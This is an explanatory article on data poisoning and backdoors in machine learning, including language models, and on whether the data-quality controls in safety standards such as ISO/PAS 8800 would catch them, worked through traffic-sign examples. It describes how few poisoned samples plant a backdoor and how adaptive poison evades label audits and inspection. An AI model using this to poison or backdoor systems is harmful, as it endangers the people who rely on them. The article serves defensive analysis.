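# Whether data-quality controls built for accidental defects catch deliberately poisoned training data

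## Accidental defects and deliberate poisoning of training data

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an adversary wants. The first known case was a 2006 attack on a program that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and large language models.

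Training data can also be defective without any adversary. Annotators misread images, sensors drift, and data collection misses conditions such as snow or darkness. A data-quality control is a check, measure or process meant to find or prevent such accidental defects. Safety standards for machine learning rely on these controls when they require data to be accurate, complete, balanced and representative. Whether the controls also catch deliberately planted samples is a separate question, and research on attacks does not answer it by itself. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, exclude accidental flaws from their taxonomy.

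### How a defect in the data becomes a defect in behaviour

A supervised model is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. The developer supplies a training set of samples, each made up of an input *x* (say, a photograph) and a label *z* (the right answer), and an algorithm looks for the parameters θ that make the total error as small as possible:

θ* = arg min Σ L(F_θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

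F_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output for the i-th input, and the loss L measures how far that output is from the label. The model's rule for recognising a stop sign comes entirely from fitting the parameters to the samples. A sample with a wrong label adds a term to the sum just as a correctly labelled one does, and the algorithm has no other information about which labels are right.

Suppose fifty photographs of stop signs in a training set are labelled "speed limit". If the fifty share no distinguishing feature, the thousands of correctly labelled stop signs outweigh them and the errors have little effect on the model. If all fifty show a yellow sticker, the model can fit every sample by associating the sticker with the "speed limit" label. Even though training has worked normally and the total error is small, the model then misreads stop signs with the sticker while reading plain ones correctly.

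Developers evaluate a trained model on held-out samples. This assumes that the available data resemble the data the model will process in use. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, treats poisoning as a challenge to that assumption.

### Kinds of poisoning

Some adversaries want the model to fail in general. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, because a model that errs everywhere is unusable. The simplest method, label flipping, gives samples wrong labels and may require doing so for a large share of the training set. Other methods require altering nearly all of it, such as *error-minimising* noise, which lets a model fit training images easily while learning little about their content. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that such noise cut accuracy on German traffic signs from 99.90% to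 10.6% when every training image carried it, but accuracy stayed above 90% when 95% of the images did.

Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's behaviour only on a few inputs that the adversary has picked in advance, such as images of one person's face. A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, object or phrase. Backdoors are more flexible because the adversary can turn an ordinary input into a target by adding the trigger, and so need not know beforehand which inputs will matter. But the adversary must be able to add the trigger, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

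An adversary can change labels, inputs or both. A dirty-label poison has a label that is visibly wrong for its content, such as a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit". A clean-label poison has a label that a human inspector would accept as correct, so the adversary has to alter the input to cause harm. Clean-label attacks suit an adversary who does not control the labelling. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures supply the labels. They add that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples, although the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes some that succeed at very small poisoning rates.

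An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only the labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) examines one such attack, FLIP. The attacker first trains models on a copy of the dataset that contains the trigger, then chooses label changes for the clean images that steer the victim's training along a similar course. The victim receives the images unaltered, so searching them for a trigger finds nothing.

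The March 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the property they violate. An *availability breakdown* disrupts the service for everyone, and an *integrity violation* makes the system produce the outputs the adversary wants.

| Kind of poisoning | Property violated | What the adversary obtains | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Availability | Lower accuracy on all inputs | NISTAML.013 |
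| Clean-label poisoning | Availability or integrity | Either result, without control of the labels | NISTAML.012 |
| Targeted poisoning | Integrity | Wrong answers on a few chosen inputs | NISTAML.024 |
| Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Wrong answers on inputs with the trigger | NISTAML.023 |
| Clean-label backdoor | Integrity | The same, without control of the labels | NISTAML.021 |

In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the page that contains most of the identifier index in the report by Vassilev and colleagues, so it is safer to look up identifiers in the body headings. The taxonomy has a separate branch for generative systems, with the same identifiers for data, targeted and backdoor poisoning. The distinction between clean and dirty labels fits that branch less well. In its first phase of training, a language model predicts the next word of ordinary text, so there are no separate labels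 to get wrong, and the poison consists of whole documents. A further category, *model poisoning*, covers adversaries who alter the parameters directly, which no check on a dataset can detect.

### The BadNets traffic-sign experiment

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated a backdoor on a task with an obvious safety consequence. In its scenario, a user sends a training set to an outside contractor, whom the user does not fully trust, and accepts the trained network only if it reaches a required accuracy on a held-out set. A malicious contractor therefore has to keep ordinary accuracy high while making the network misbehave on inputs he chooses.

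The dataset held 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning), with a box marking each sign's position. Gu and colleagues trained a standard object detector, Faster R-CNN, on the unaltered images as a baseline. They then copied training images and added a trigger near the bottom of the sign, about the size of a Post-it note and scaled to the sign's size. They changed the label of the altered stop signs to "speed limit". The triggers they tested were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower.

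Two measures describe the outcome. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the adversary intended.

| Network | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
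| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

With the yellow square, average clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and the network classified nine in ten stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. With the flower, average clean accuracy rose slightly. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The sticker alone does not explain these errors, because in a second version of the attack, which changed the label to a random wrong class, the baseline network, which had no backdoor, still classified 82.0% of stickered signs correctly, compared with 1.3% for the backdoored network.

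The averages don't show that accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped by 5.4 points with the yellow square and by 12 with the bomb. A user who compared each class with an honestly trained baseline would have noticed the drop. But a user who outsources the training usually has no such baseline built from the same data, and low accuracy on one class is common and has many innocent causes.

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US network and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the backdoor trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that had never been backdoored. Because the Swedish dataset contained no poison, even a perfect audit of it would have found nothing.

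The following confusion table uses invented numbers to show how the two measures can differ. A backdoored classifier labels 1,000 ordinary signs, then labels the 300 stop signs among them again with a sticker on each.

| What the sign is | Read as stop | Read as speed limit | Read as warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, no sticker (300) | 288 | 8 | 4 |
| Speed limit (300) | 9 | 285 | 6 |
| Warning (400) | 6 | 6 | 388 |
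| Stop, with sticker (300) | 9 | 288 | 3 |

Clean accuracy is (288 + 285 + 388) / 1,000, or 96.1%. The attack success rate is 288 / 300, or 96%. An ordinary test set contains only the first three rows. Even if it accidentally included three stop signs with stickers and the model misread all three, accuracy would fall from 96.1% to 95.8%, too small a drop for anyone to investigate.

Comparing attack success rates requires care because studies measure them on different inputs. Gu and colleagues counted only stop signs with stickers, while other researchers put the trigger on every class except the target. A clean model also misclassifies some triggered inputs as the target class. Dey and Islam measured this error rate at 0.1% for trucks read as deer and 6.1% for dogs read as cats, so a 6% success rate indicates a working backdoor in the first case but only ordinary confusion in the second.

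### Where accidents and poison differ

Accidental defects and deliberate poisoning differ largely in whether the errors are independent of one another. Label noise usually means wrong labels that arise by accident, either at random or through systematic annotator error, and training tolerates a lot of it. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one and still reached an accuracy above 90%. If 100 random labels fall evenly over ten digits, each wrong digit gets about ten of them and the right digit gets about eleven, counting the clean label. A model can learn from that small lead, but it needs a larger dataset to do so.

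Poisoned labels err in the same direction instead of cancelling out. In the FLIP attack from truck to deer, Dey and Islam counted 1,500 changed labels, of which 1,297 were on images of trucks and 1,209 were changed to "deer". For dogs and cats, the corresponding figures were 1,416 and 1,499. The attack's procedure did not require this concentration, which resulted from the search for effective changes. However, independence of errors does not perfectly separate accidental defects from poisoning, because a group of annotators who cannot tell certain dogs from cats would produce a similar concentration of errors.

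Errors that all push a model in the same direction can be effective even when there are few of them. The *poison rate* is the share of training samples that are poisoned. It should be reported with the absolute number, because the two can give very different impressions. FLIP changed 3% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images, and the trained model then assigned 99.7% of triggered images to the attacker's class. In *CIS-BA* (2025), where the trigger for an object detector was a person holding an umbrella overhead, attack success levelled off once the poison rate passed 0.9%. *RPP* (2026) reports a preliminary success rate of more than 95% at a poison rate of 0.3%, on data with extreme class imbalance. The share and the count rise together in a dataset of fixed size, so results like these cannot show which of the two matters.

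Experiments on language models have separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with the larger ones trained on proportionally more clean text. A backdoor that spoils the model's output took hold reliably with 250 poisoned documents at every size, but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. *SilentCall* (2026), which planted hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model over 161 training runs, also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, but its threshold was higher. No backdoor took hold below 750 poisoned examples, even where they made up 49% of the data, and most of the successes began at around 1,000. The threshold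 therefore depends on the attack and the stage of training, but adding clean data does not by itself prevent a backdoor.

Inspecting a random sample of the data is unlikely to reveal poisoning when the poison rate is very low. At a poison rate *r*, the chance that *n* randomly drawn examples include at least one poisoned one is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 100 examples, that chance is 95% at a poison rate of 3% and 26% at 0.3%. At 0.00016%, it is less than 2% even with 10,000 examples, and the inspector would still have to recognise the poison.

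Accidental defects often lower a model's accuracy, but backdoors mostly do not. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random label flips with a backdoor on the same data. Random flips affecting 20% of the samples lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on handwritten digits from 90.1% to 83.0%. A backdoor at the same rate left accuracy at 89.8% and had an attack success rate of 98.8%. The study is small (8,000 training images per dataset), its trigger is a conspicuous white square, and its poison rates are high by the standards of the field. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, lost less than one point of accuracy to the same 20% of random flips, so steady accuracy is weak evidence even that the labels are right.

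Other results also show that poisoned models can stay accurate on clean data. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), a face-recognition network trained with 500 poisoned images scored 98.34% on clean faces, compared with 97.86% for a network trained without poisoned images, and misclassified 99.19% of faces with the trigger. FLIP lowers clean accuracy more, by about three points. Availability poisoning is the exception because it is meant to lower accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues consider it usually detectable from standard performance metrics.

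The last difference, which does not show up in the data's statistics, is that an adversary can read about a check and change the poison to evade it. Accidental errors do not change in response to a check, so one that found 80% of them last year will probably do about as well on similar data this year. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Such attacks have a long record of success in neighbouring fields, and Vassilev and colleagues cite work that got around 13 published defences against manipulated inputs by tailoring the attack to each. When Dey and Islam gave their attacker the defender's scoring code, the kind of label audit that had performed best against the ordinary attack was the first to fail. A detection rate measured on accidental errors, or on poison not designed to evade the check, is therefore weak evidence of how well the check will work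 against the next adversary.

### A test for each data-quality control

Three questions apply to any data-quality control: what it computes, what it assumes about defects, and whether an adversary can satisfy it and still succeed. Held-out accuracy, for example, is the share of correct answers on samples set aside from the same collection. It assumes that any defect that matters will cause errors on inputs of that kind. The contractor in *BadNets* passed this check without effort because the held-out set contained no stickers.

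Human inspection of labels works better, and it shows that evading a check and planting a backdoor are separate problems for the attacker. The inspector compares each label with the content of the sample and assumes that a harmful sample looks wrong. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) confirms that standard backdoor poison is easy to find by its incorrect labels. An attacker can avoid this by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so that every label is correct. These images pass inspection but fail to plant the backdoor, because a model can classify them by their ordinary content without learning the trigger. The attack worked only when the attacker also altered the images slightly to make them harder to classify, which made the trigger more useful for classification. Inspection therefore stops the crude attack, but an attacker willing to do this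 extra work can still get past it.

Success in the third question refers to the behaviour of the model trained on the data that passes the check. A detection score is a poor substitute because the few poisoned samples that remain may be enough for the attack to work. Dey and Islam found cases in which the audit with the better score resulted in the more dangerous model. A check also succeeds if an attacker can evade it only by giving up most of the attack's effect. The detector in *RPP* is mathematically guaranteed to flag poisoned samples whose trigger exceeds a certain size. An attacker can stay below that size, but every attack in the evaluation then struggled to keep a high success rate at the same poison rate.

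## What safety standards require of training data

A safety standard sets the properties that a dataset must have. Engineers choose a check for each property and keep the results as evidence that the system is safe. For road vehicles, the relevant document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can issue faster than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision (stage 90.92) in February 2026, so the requirements may change.

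### The defects that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It extends two older standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a processor crash. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but not well enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot see through fog.

ISO's scope statement covers unsafe vehicle behaviour due to output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A model that misses a worn stop sign at dusk has an output insufficiency. A bug that crops every image incorrectly is a systematic error, and a bit flip in a memory chip is a random hardware error.

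None of these terms refers to an attacker, but a backdoor could still be in scope. A car that misreads a stop sign because of a sticker has produced an insufficient output, even if an attacker caused the error. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, summarises the document's requirements. They include evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties", and a backdoor is a function that the developer did not intend.

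Other parts of the document suggest that its drafters had accidents in mind. None of the five related AI safety publications tabulated in the introduction is a cybersecurity standard, and the introduction describes the safety analysis as focused on insufficiencies. Training slides on ISO/PAS 8800 from Jama Software (2025), a supplier of engineering software, give a definition of AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to AI errors caused by faults and functional insufficiencies. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably treat a backdoor as an insufficiency to look for, or leave backdoors entirely to its security department. The second reading is risky if the security department assumes that the data engineers have already checked the dataset.

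### The dataset lifecycle and its safety analysis

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers data. It treats a dataset much as engineers treat software, as something to specify, build, test and maintain. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe the stages:

1. Requirements state what the dataset must contain, such as a minimum number of night-time images.
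2. Design sets out how to obtain the data, including the sensors, the simulated scenes and the accompanying records of weather and location.
3. Implementation is the collection, generation and labelling of the data.
4. Verification checks the finished dataset against its requirements.
5. Validation checks whether the dataset serves its intended use.
6. Maintenance keeps it up to date while the system is in service.

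ISO/PAS 8800 arranges these stages as a V, with specification and construction on the left arm and testing on the right, so that each test corresponds to an earlier decision. Developers must also be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they must be traceable in both directions. For example, an engineer should be able to start from "the system shall detect stop signs in fog" and find the requirement for foggy images, or start from the foggy images and find the reason for collecting them.

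This arrangement is good at revealing missing data, because each safety requirement calls for certain samples. It is less suited to revealing harmful additions. For example, an image of a stop sign with a sticker, labeled "speed limit", violates a dataset requirement only if someone has written one that excludes it, such as a limit on wrong labels.

The dataset safety analysis is where such a requirement could originate. Hawkins lists its tasks as identifying possible dataset insufficiencies, their root causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement. The developer then specifies countermeasures. Abbaspour and colleagues compare four established methods for this work:

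| Method | How it works | Dataset example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Analysts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset | No pedestrians at night | Depends on expert judgement |
| Fault tree analysis (FTA) | Analysts start from a hazard and trace it back to its causes | The car misses a pedestrian because training images of pedestrians were lacking | Needs a hazard that someone has already defined |
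| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Analysts take each possible failure and work out its effect | A labelling error | May miss interactions between failures |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Analysts look for unsafe control actions in the interactions of a system, including its training | A shift in the data makes the model fail | Produces many scenarios that are hard to rank |

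All four methods could account for an attacker. In a fault tree, for example, the hazard "the car drives past a stop sign" could include a branch for deliberately changed labels. But the analyst must first think of an attacker, and the usual examples of dataset failures do not include one. FMEA is especially weak here because it considers failures one at a time. Relabelled stop signs cause harm through the sticker they share, and Abbaspour and colleagues warn that FMEA can miss this kind of interaction.

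### Nine properties of a dataset

Abbaspour and colleagues list nine dataset safety properties from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Their working definitions distinguish accuracy, which concerns the annotations, from correctness, which concerns whether the recorded data match the real-world phenomenon. A photograph with a wrong label fails on accuracy, and a distance reading from a badly calibrated sensor fails on correctness.

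Completeness means that the data cover the intended inputs, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances, and that no required fields are empty. Representativeness means that the mix of data resembles the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the system to work. A dataset with a thousand night-time images among ten million could be complete in its coverage of darkness but still unrepresentative for a taxi that works at night.

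Independence means that information does not leak between datasets, particularly from the training set to the test set. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a model trained on one frame will do well on the next without learning anything general. Engineers guard against leakage by comparing images across the sets or by taking the sets from different places.

Abbaspour and colleagues define integrity, the requirement that sounds closest to poisoning, as controls against data corruption or processing errors. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which would also cover secretly changed labels. They found explicit evidence of integrity for three widely used public driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, based on calibrated and synchronised sensors, orderly packaging and public evaluation tools. This evidence shows that the equipment worked and the files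 are well formed, but it would look the same if an insider had relabelled fifty signs.

The same assessment rated the evidence for accuracy as only partial in all three datasets because the publications did not report quantified audits of the labels. A developer who adopts one of these datasets therefore has no published error rate to compare with its own inspection results. The labels may still be accurate, since Abbaspour and colleagues assessed what the publications document and did not inspect the data.

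Their sample tests show how engineers turn a required property into a pass-or-fail check. One requirement is for at least 10,000 training and validation images, all annotated. A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails, and the developer learns that 1,500 images skipped annotation. Another requirement is that pedestrians in the images be at most 70% hidden, and test cases at 69.9%, 70.0% and 70.1% confirm that the software enforces the limit. These tests are effective at catching a broken pipeline, but an attacker's image passes the first if it has any annotation, and neither test checks whether the class label is correct.

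Abbaspour and colleagues leave dataset security to future research, though they call protection against adversarial attacks and unauthorised modification imperative. They propose access control, secure handling and threat modelling. These measures all protect the dataset from people who are not authorised to change it, but they would not reveal a poisoned image that arrived through an authorised supplier.

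### General data-quality characteristics

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in any industry. Part 1 gives the terms, concepts and examples, and the European standards body CEN has adopted it as *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning* (ISO/IEC, 2025). Part 2 (2024) covers measures, which are numbers an engineer computes from a dataset.

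An older and more general list is in ISO/IEC 25012, from 2008. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, it has fifteen characteristics, which it divides by whether they belong to the data themselves or depend on the computer system that holds them:

| Group | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Inherent in the data | Accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility, currentness |
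| Both inherent and system-dependent | Accessibility, compliance, confidentiality, efficiency, precision, traceability, understandability |
| System-dependent | Availability, portability, recoverability |

Accuracy, precision, consistency and credibility concern whether the values are right, or at least believable. Completeness and currentness concern whether anything is missing or out of date. Traceability concerns the data's history. Most of the other data-quality characteristics concern whether people and machines can obtain and use the data.

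Information security traditionally aims at confidentiality, integrity and availability. ISO/IEC 25012 includes confidentiality and availability among its characteristics but not integrity, which here means protection against unauthorised changes such as poisoning. An insider with legitimate access can alter a dataset while it remains confidential and available. Traceability helps identify the person afterwards, if the record itself is sound.

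Measures for such characteristics are often simple ratios. Two plausible examples, which are illustrations and not formulas from ISO/IEC 5259-2, are:

Completeness of annotation = images with an annotation / images that need one

Estimated label accuracy = correct labels in an inspected sample / labels inspected

In the failing dataset above, completeness of annotation is 9,500 / 11,000, or 86%. A ratio like this gives every defect the same weight. Fifty wrong labels among 52,000 images reduce label accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, whether they are scattered mistakes or deliberate poisoning.

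The ISO 8000 series defines quality as conformance to stated requirements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the same data can therefore conform to one requirement and fail another. By this definition, a poisoned dataset that meets every stated requirement is high quality. The definition works well for suppliers and customers who need to agree on what to deliver, but checks based on it detect poison only if someone wrote a requirement that the poison fails.

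### Where standards place malicious data

In the car industry, specialists generally treat poisoning as a security matter. *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) discusses ISO/PAS 8800 under AI safety standards and data poisoning under security risks. Its definition of poisoning includes removing data as well as inserting false information, so an attacker who deleted the images of a rare but dangerous situation would be poisoning the data. The resulting gap would be indistinguishable from an ordinary one, so a completeness check could find it.

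Wooderson and colleagues name two standards on AI security, ISO/IEC 27090 and a European standard on cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, both of which were in early development in August 2025. They also name UN Regulation 155, which makes cybersecurity part of vehicle approval in markets such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. A manufacturer could therefore certify a car's cybersecurity before an established standard existed for the security of its AI components.

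ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces, from concept to decommissioning. It does not prescribe specific technology. A training set is not part of the vehicle, although the resulting model is. A thorough risk assessment would trace the model back to its data, but an assessor who reads the scope narrowly could stop at the finished model.

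Wooderson and colleagues also summarise which attacks apply to which vehicle functions. They list training-data poisoning for object detection and battery-health prediction, but for traffic-sign recognition they list only adversarial examples, which are inputs manipulated at the time of use. An engineer who used the summary as a checklist would miss poisoning attacks on traffic-sign recognition, like the one in *BadNets*.

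In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also separates data management from information security, but covers both in one document. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning sets separate objectives for each, and an applicant must meet both. EASA has since moved from guidance towards rules with its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

Some safety engineers group poisoning with ordinary defects. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, mentions bias, poisoning and omission together in the foreword to its guidance on data. This helps in practice because the people who check a dataset for omissions are also best placed to notice a strange group of labels.

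### The BSI traffic-sign example

Hawkins's January 2025 use case for BSI shows how engineers might apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a machine-learning component that detects traffic signs in video from an automated vehicle's camera. The component draws a box around each sign and assigns it a class. The example focuses on stop signs.

The vehicle's safety requirements come first. The component must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the planned path, and must place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It must also limit false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Hawkins combines these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that reflects missed signs, false detections and the position of the bounding boxes. The component must reach this score across specified levels of rain, fog,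 glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

The data requirements follow from these performance requirements. Hawkins groups the data requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The example dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes. The images come from roads in Germany, although the vehicle is meant for the United Kingdom.

| Requirement | What it demands | How the developer validates it |
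|---|---|---|
| DR1, relevance | Images sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | The cameras differ, but their performance is comparable and the image resolution identical |
| DR2, relevance | Only signs that occur on UK roads | The developer searches for irrelevant German signs and removes them |
| DR3, accuracy | Boxes that contain the whole sign, even where something hides part of it | Staff receive training before they label, and reviewers check the boxes in random samples |
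| DR4, balance | An equal number of samples for each sign in the UK regulations | Records show too few warnings for particular wildlife, which the developer merges into one class, and too many speed-restriction signs, of which it uses only some |
| DR5, completeness | Samples for each viable combination of weather, lighting, obscuration and damage | An analysis finds too little heavy rain, and the developer adds synthetic images |

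The validation is looser than the requirements. The UK regulations define far more than 43 signs, so a German dataset with 43 classes cannot contain equal numbers of all of them. DR5 is even harder to meet. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three each, giving 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of 43 classes would require 74,304 images, more than the dataset holds. Some combinations are not viable, such as strong glare in dense fog, and synthetic images can supply some of the missing ones. Hawkins presents the example as a single iteration of a process that a real project would repeat, so these shortfalls are not surprising, but they show that a requirement can be much stricter than the evidence used to show it was met.

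Hawkins does not name the dataset, but it is probably the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection that researchers also use to study backdoors. Its size, 43 classes and German origin all match. However, GTSRB images are cropped to a single sign and have only one class for wild animals, whereas the example trains a detector for whole video frames and merges several wildlife classes. If the developer did use a public benchmark, an attacker could get the same images and more easily prepare the FLIP attack, which requires a copy of the victim's dataset to choose its label changes.

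The use case does not mention poisoning or tampering. It covers only errors from functional insufficiencies and assumes that other work covers hardware failures and systematic faults. But its requirements are detailed enough to work out how they would affect poisoned data. Suppose an attacker has supplied fifty images of stop signs with a yellow sticker and labelled each image "speed limit".

DR1 and DR2 do not exclude the fifty poisoned images, because the images come from a suitable camera and both stop signs and speed limits exist on UK roads. DR3 concerns the boxes, which the attacker can draw correctly. Reviewers who sample the data for DR3 might also notice a wrong class label, but a sample of 500 of the 52,000 images has only a 38% chance of including at least one of the fifty. If they did notice one, they might correct it as an ordinary mistake without searching for others.

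DR4 could weaken the attack by chance. The fifty poisoned images are in the speed-restriction class, which has too many signs, so the developer discards some to balance the classes. If it keeps a third at random, about 17 poisoned images remain. Whether a model learns a backdoor can depend on the number of poisoned samples, so this might be enough to prevent one, although an attacker who knows about the balancing can supply more images. DR5 provides no such protection, because it requires signs with 10% of their surface obscured and signs with minor damage, which makes a sign with a sticker look like useful data.

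Splitting the data into training and test sets can increase the risk from poisoning. In the example, the developer sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If the collection was already poisoned, about a fifth of the poisoned images go into the test set, where the stickered stop signs are again labelled "speed limit". A backdoored model gains points for matching these labels, while a sound model loses points. The developer uses this test to choose among many candidate models, so the selection would slightly favour one that has learned the backdoor. The final verification avoids this problem because people outside the development team create its dataset. That dataset is unlikely to contain the poisoned images, but it is also unlikely to contain the trigger needed to reveal the backdoor.

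Verification in the example includes searching for the point where performance becomes unacceptable. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. Such a search is a good way to find weaknesses that grow with known conditions. A backdoor depends on a pattern that is not among those conditions, so thicker haze does not reveal it.

The developer also starts training from the parameters of a network previously used in an autonomous truck, to save time and computing power. DR1 to DR5 apply to the new images but not to the data used to train the earlier network. A backdoor can persist through retraining on clean images, as it did with the Swedish signs in *BadNets*, so one in the earlier network could get past all five requirements.

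### Properties, checks and the defects they target

The table below combines the nine properties that Abbaspour and colleagues list with the two further criteria in the BSI example, relevance and balance. The checks are typical, and a project may use others.

| Property | Usual check | Accidental defect it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reviewers inspect a sample of labels and boxes and estimate an error rate | An annotator misreads a sign or draws a box too small |
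| Completeness | Engineers compare the data with coverage targets and look for empty fields | No night-time images, or images without annotations |
| Correctness | Engineers check the calibration and synchronisation of the sensors | A misaligned sensor records objects in the wrong place |
| Independence | Software searches for similar images or shared locations across training and test sets | Consecutive video frames in both sets |
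| Integrity | Software checks file formats, value ranges and missing entries | A damaged file or a faulty conversion |
| Representativeness | Engineers compare the distribution of the data with the operational design domain | Mostly sunny images for a vehicle that will drive in rain |
| Temporality | Engineers track dataset versions and monitor changes over time | Sign designs that are no longer in use |
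| Traceability | Engineers keep versioned records that link data to their source and requirements | Nobody knows which version trained the model |
| Verifiability | Engineers write requirements with measurable pass criteria | A demand for "diverse data" that no test can confirm |
| Relevance | Engineers review the camera, the location and the types of object | German signs in a dataset for UK roads |
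| Balance | Software counts the samples in each class | Too few examples of a rare warning sign |

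## Label-error checks against deliberately wrong labels

A stop sign labelled "speed limit" is an annotation error whether a tired annotator or an attacker made it. Checks for wrong labels are therefore more likely than most data-quality controls to catch dirty-label poison. Their main weakness is that software often has to learn what a stop sign looks like from the same data that the attacker may have changed, whereas a human reviewer brings knowledge from outside the dataset.

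### Random inspection

Reviewers can check labels by looking at randomly chosen images, as they do for bounding boxes under requirement DR3 in the traffic-sign example by Hawkins. A sample of 500 of the example's 52,000 images has less than a 40% chance of including any of about fifty poisoned ones. Setting the formula for that chance, 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, equal to 0.95 gives the sample size that reviewers need for a 95% chance:

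n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

If 52 of the 52,000 images are poisoned (0.1%), reviewers must inspect about 3,000 images. If an attacker plants the same 52 images in a dataset ten times as large, reviewers must inspect about 30,000.

Reviewers who suspect a particular class can check fewer images. With 43 classes of equal size, each holds about 1,200 images, so an attacker who puts all 52 poisoned images in one class raises the poison rate there to about 4%. A random sample of 70 images from that class then has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image. Sampling 70 from every class would again require about 3,000 images, so reviewers need to know which class to suspect. The safety analysis can help them choose, because mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is more dangerous than confusing two wildlife warnings.

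These figures assume the reviewer recognises every poisoned image. A reviewer who recognises only half needs to inspect about 6,000 images to reach the same 95%. Clean-label poison passes this kind of inspection regardless of sample size.

Finding one poisoned image does not remove the others. A sample of 3,000 images contains three of the 52 poisoned ones on average, so correcting those leaves 49 in the dataset. If annotators also mislabel 1% of images by accident, the same sample contains about 30 ordinary errors. A reviewer who corrects all 33 and records an error rate of 1.1% has completed the data-quality task but left the backdoor almost intact. To find the attack, the reviewer must check what the errors have in common, such as a sticker, a supplier or the same pair of classes.

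### Inspecting the labels that a clean model doubts

A model can help reviewers by choosing which images they inspect. In a test reported in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, researchers trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, then used it to compute the loss on each of 50,000 training images, 100 of which carried standard dirty-label poison. The loss is high when the classifier gives the assigned label a low probability. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, roughly thirty times the average of 0.6 expected in a random sample of 300.

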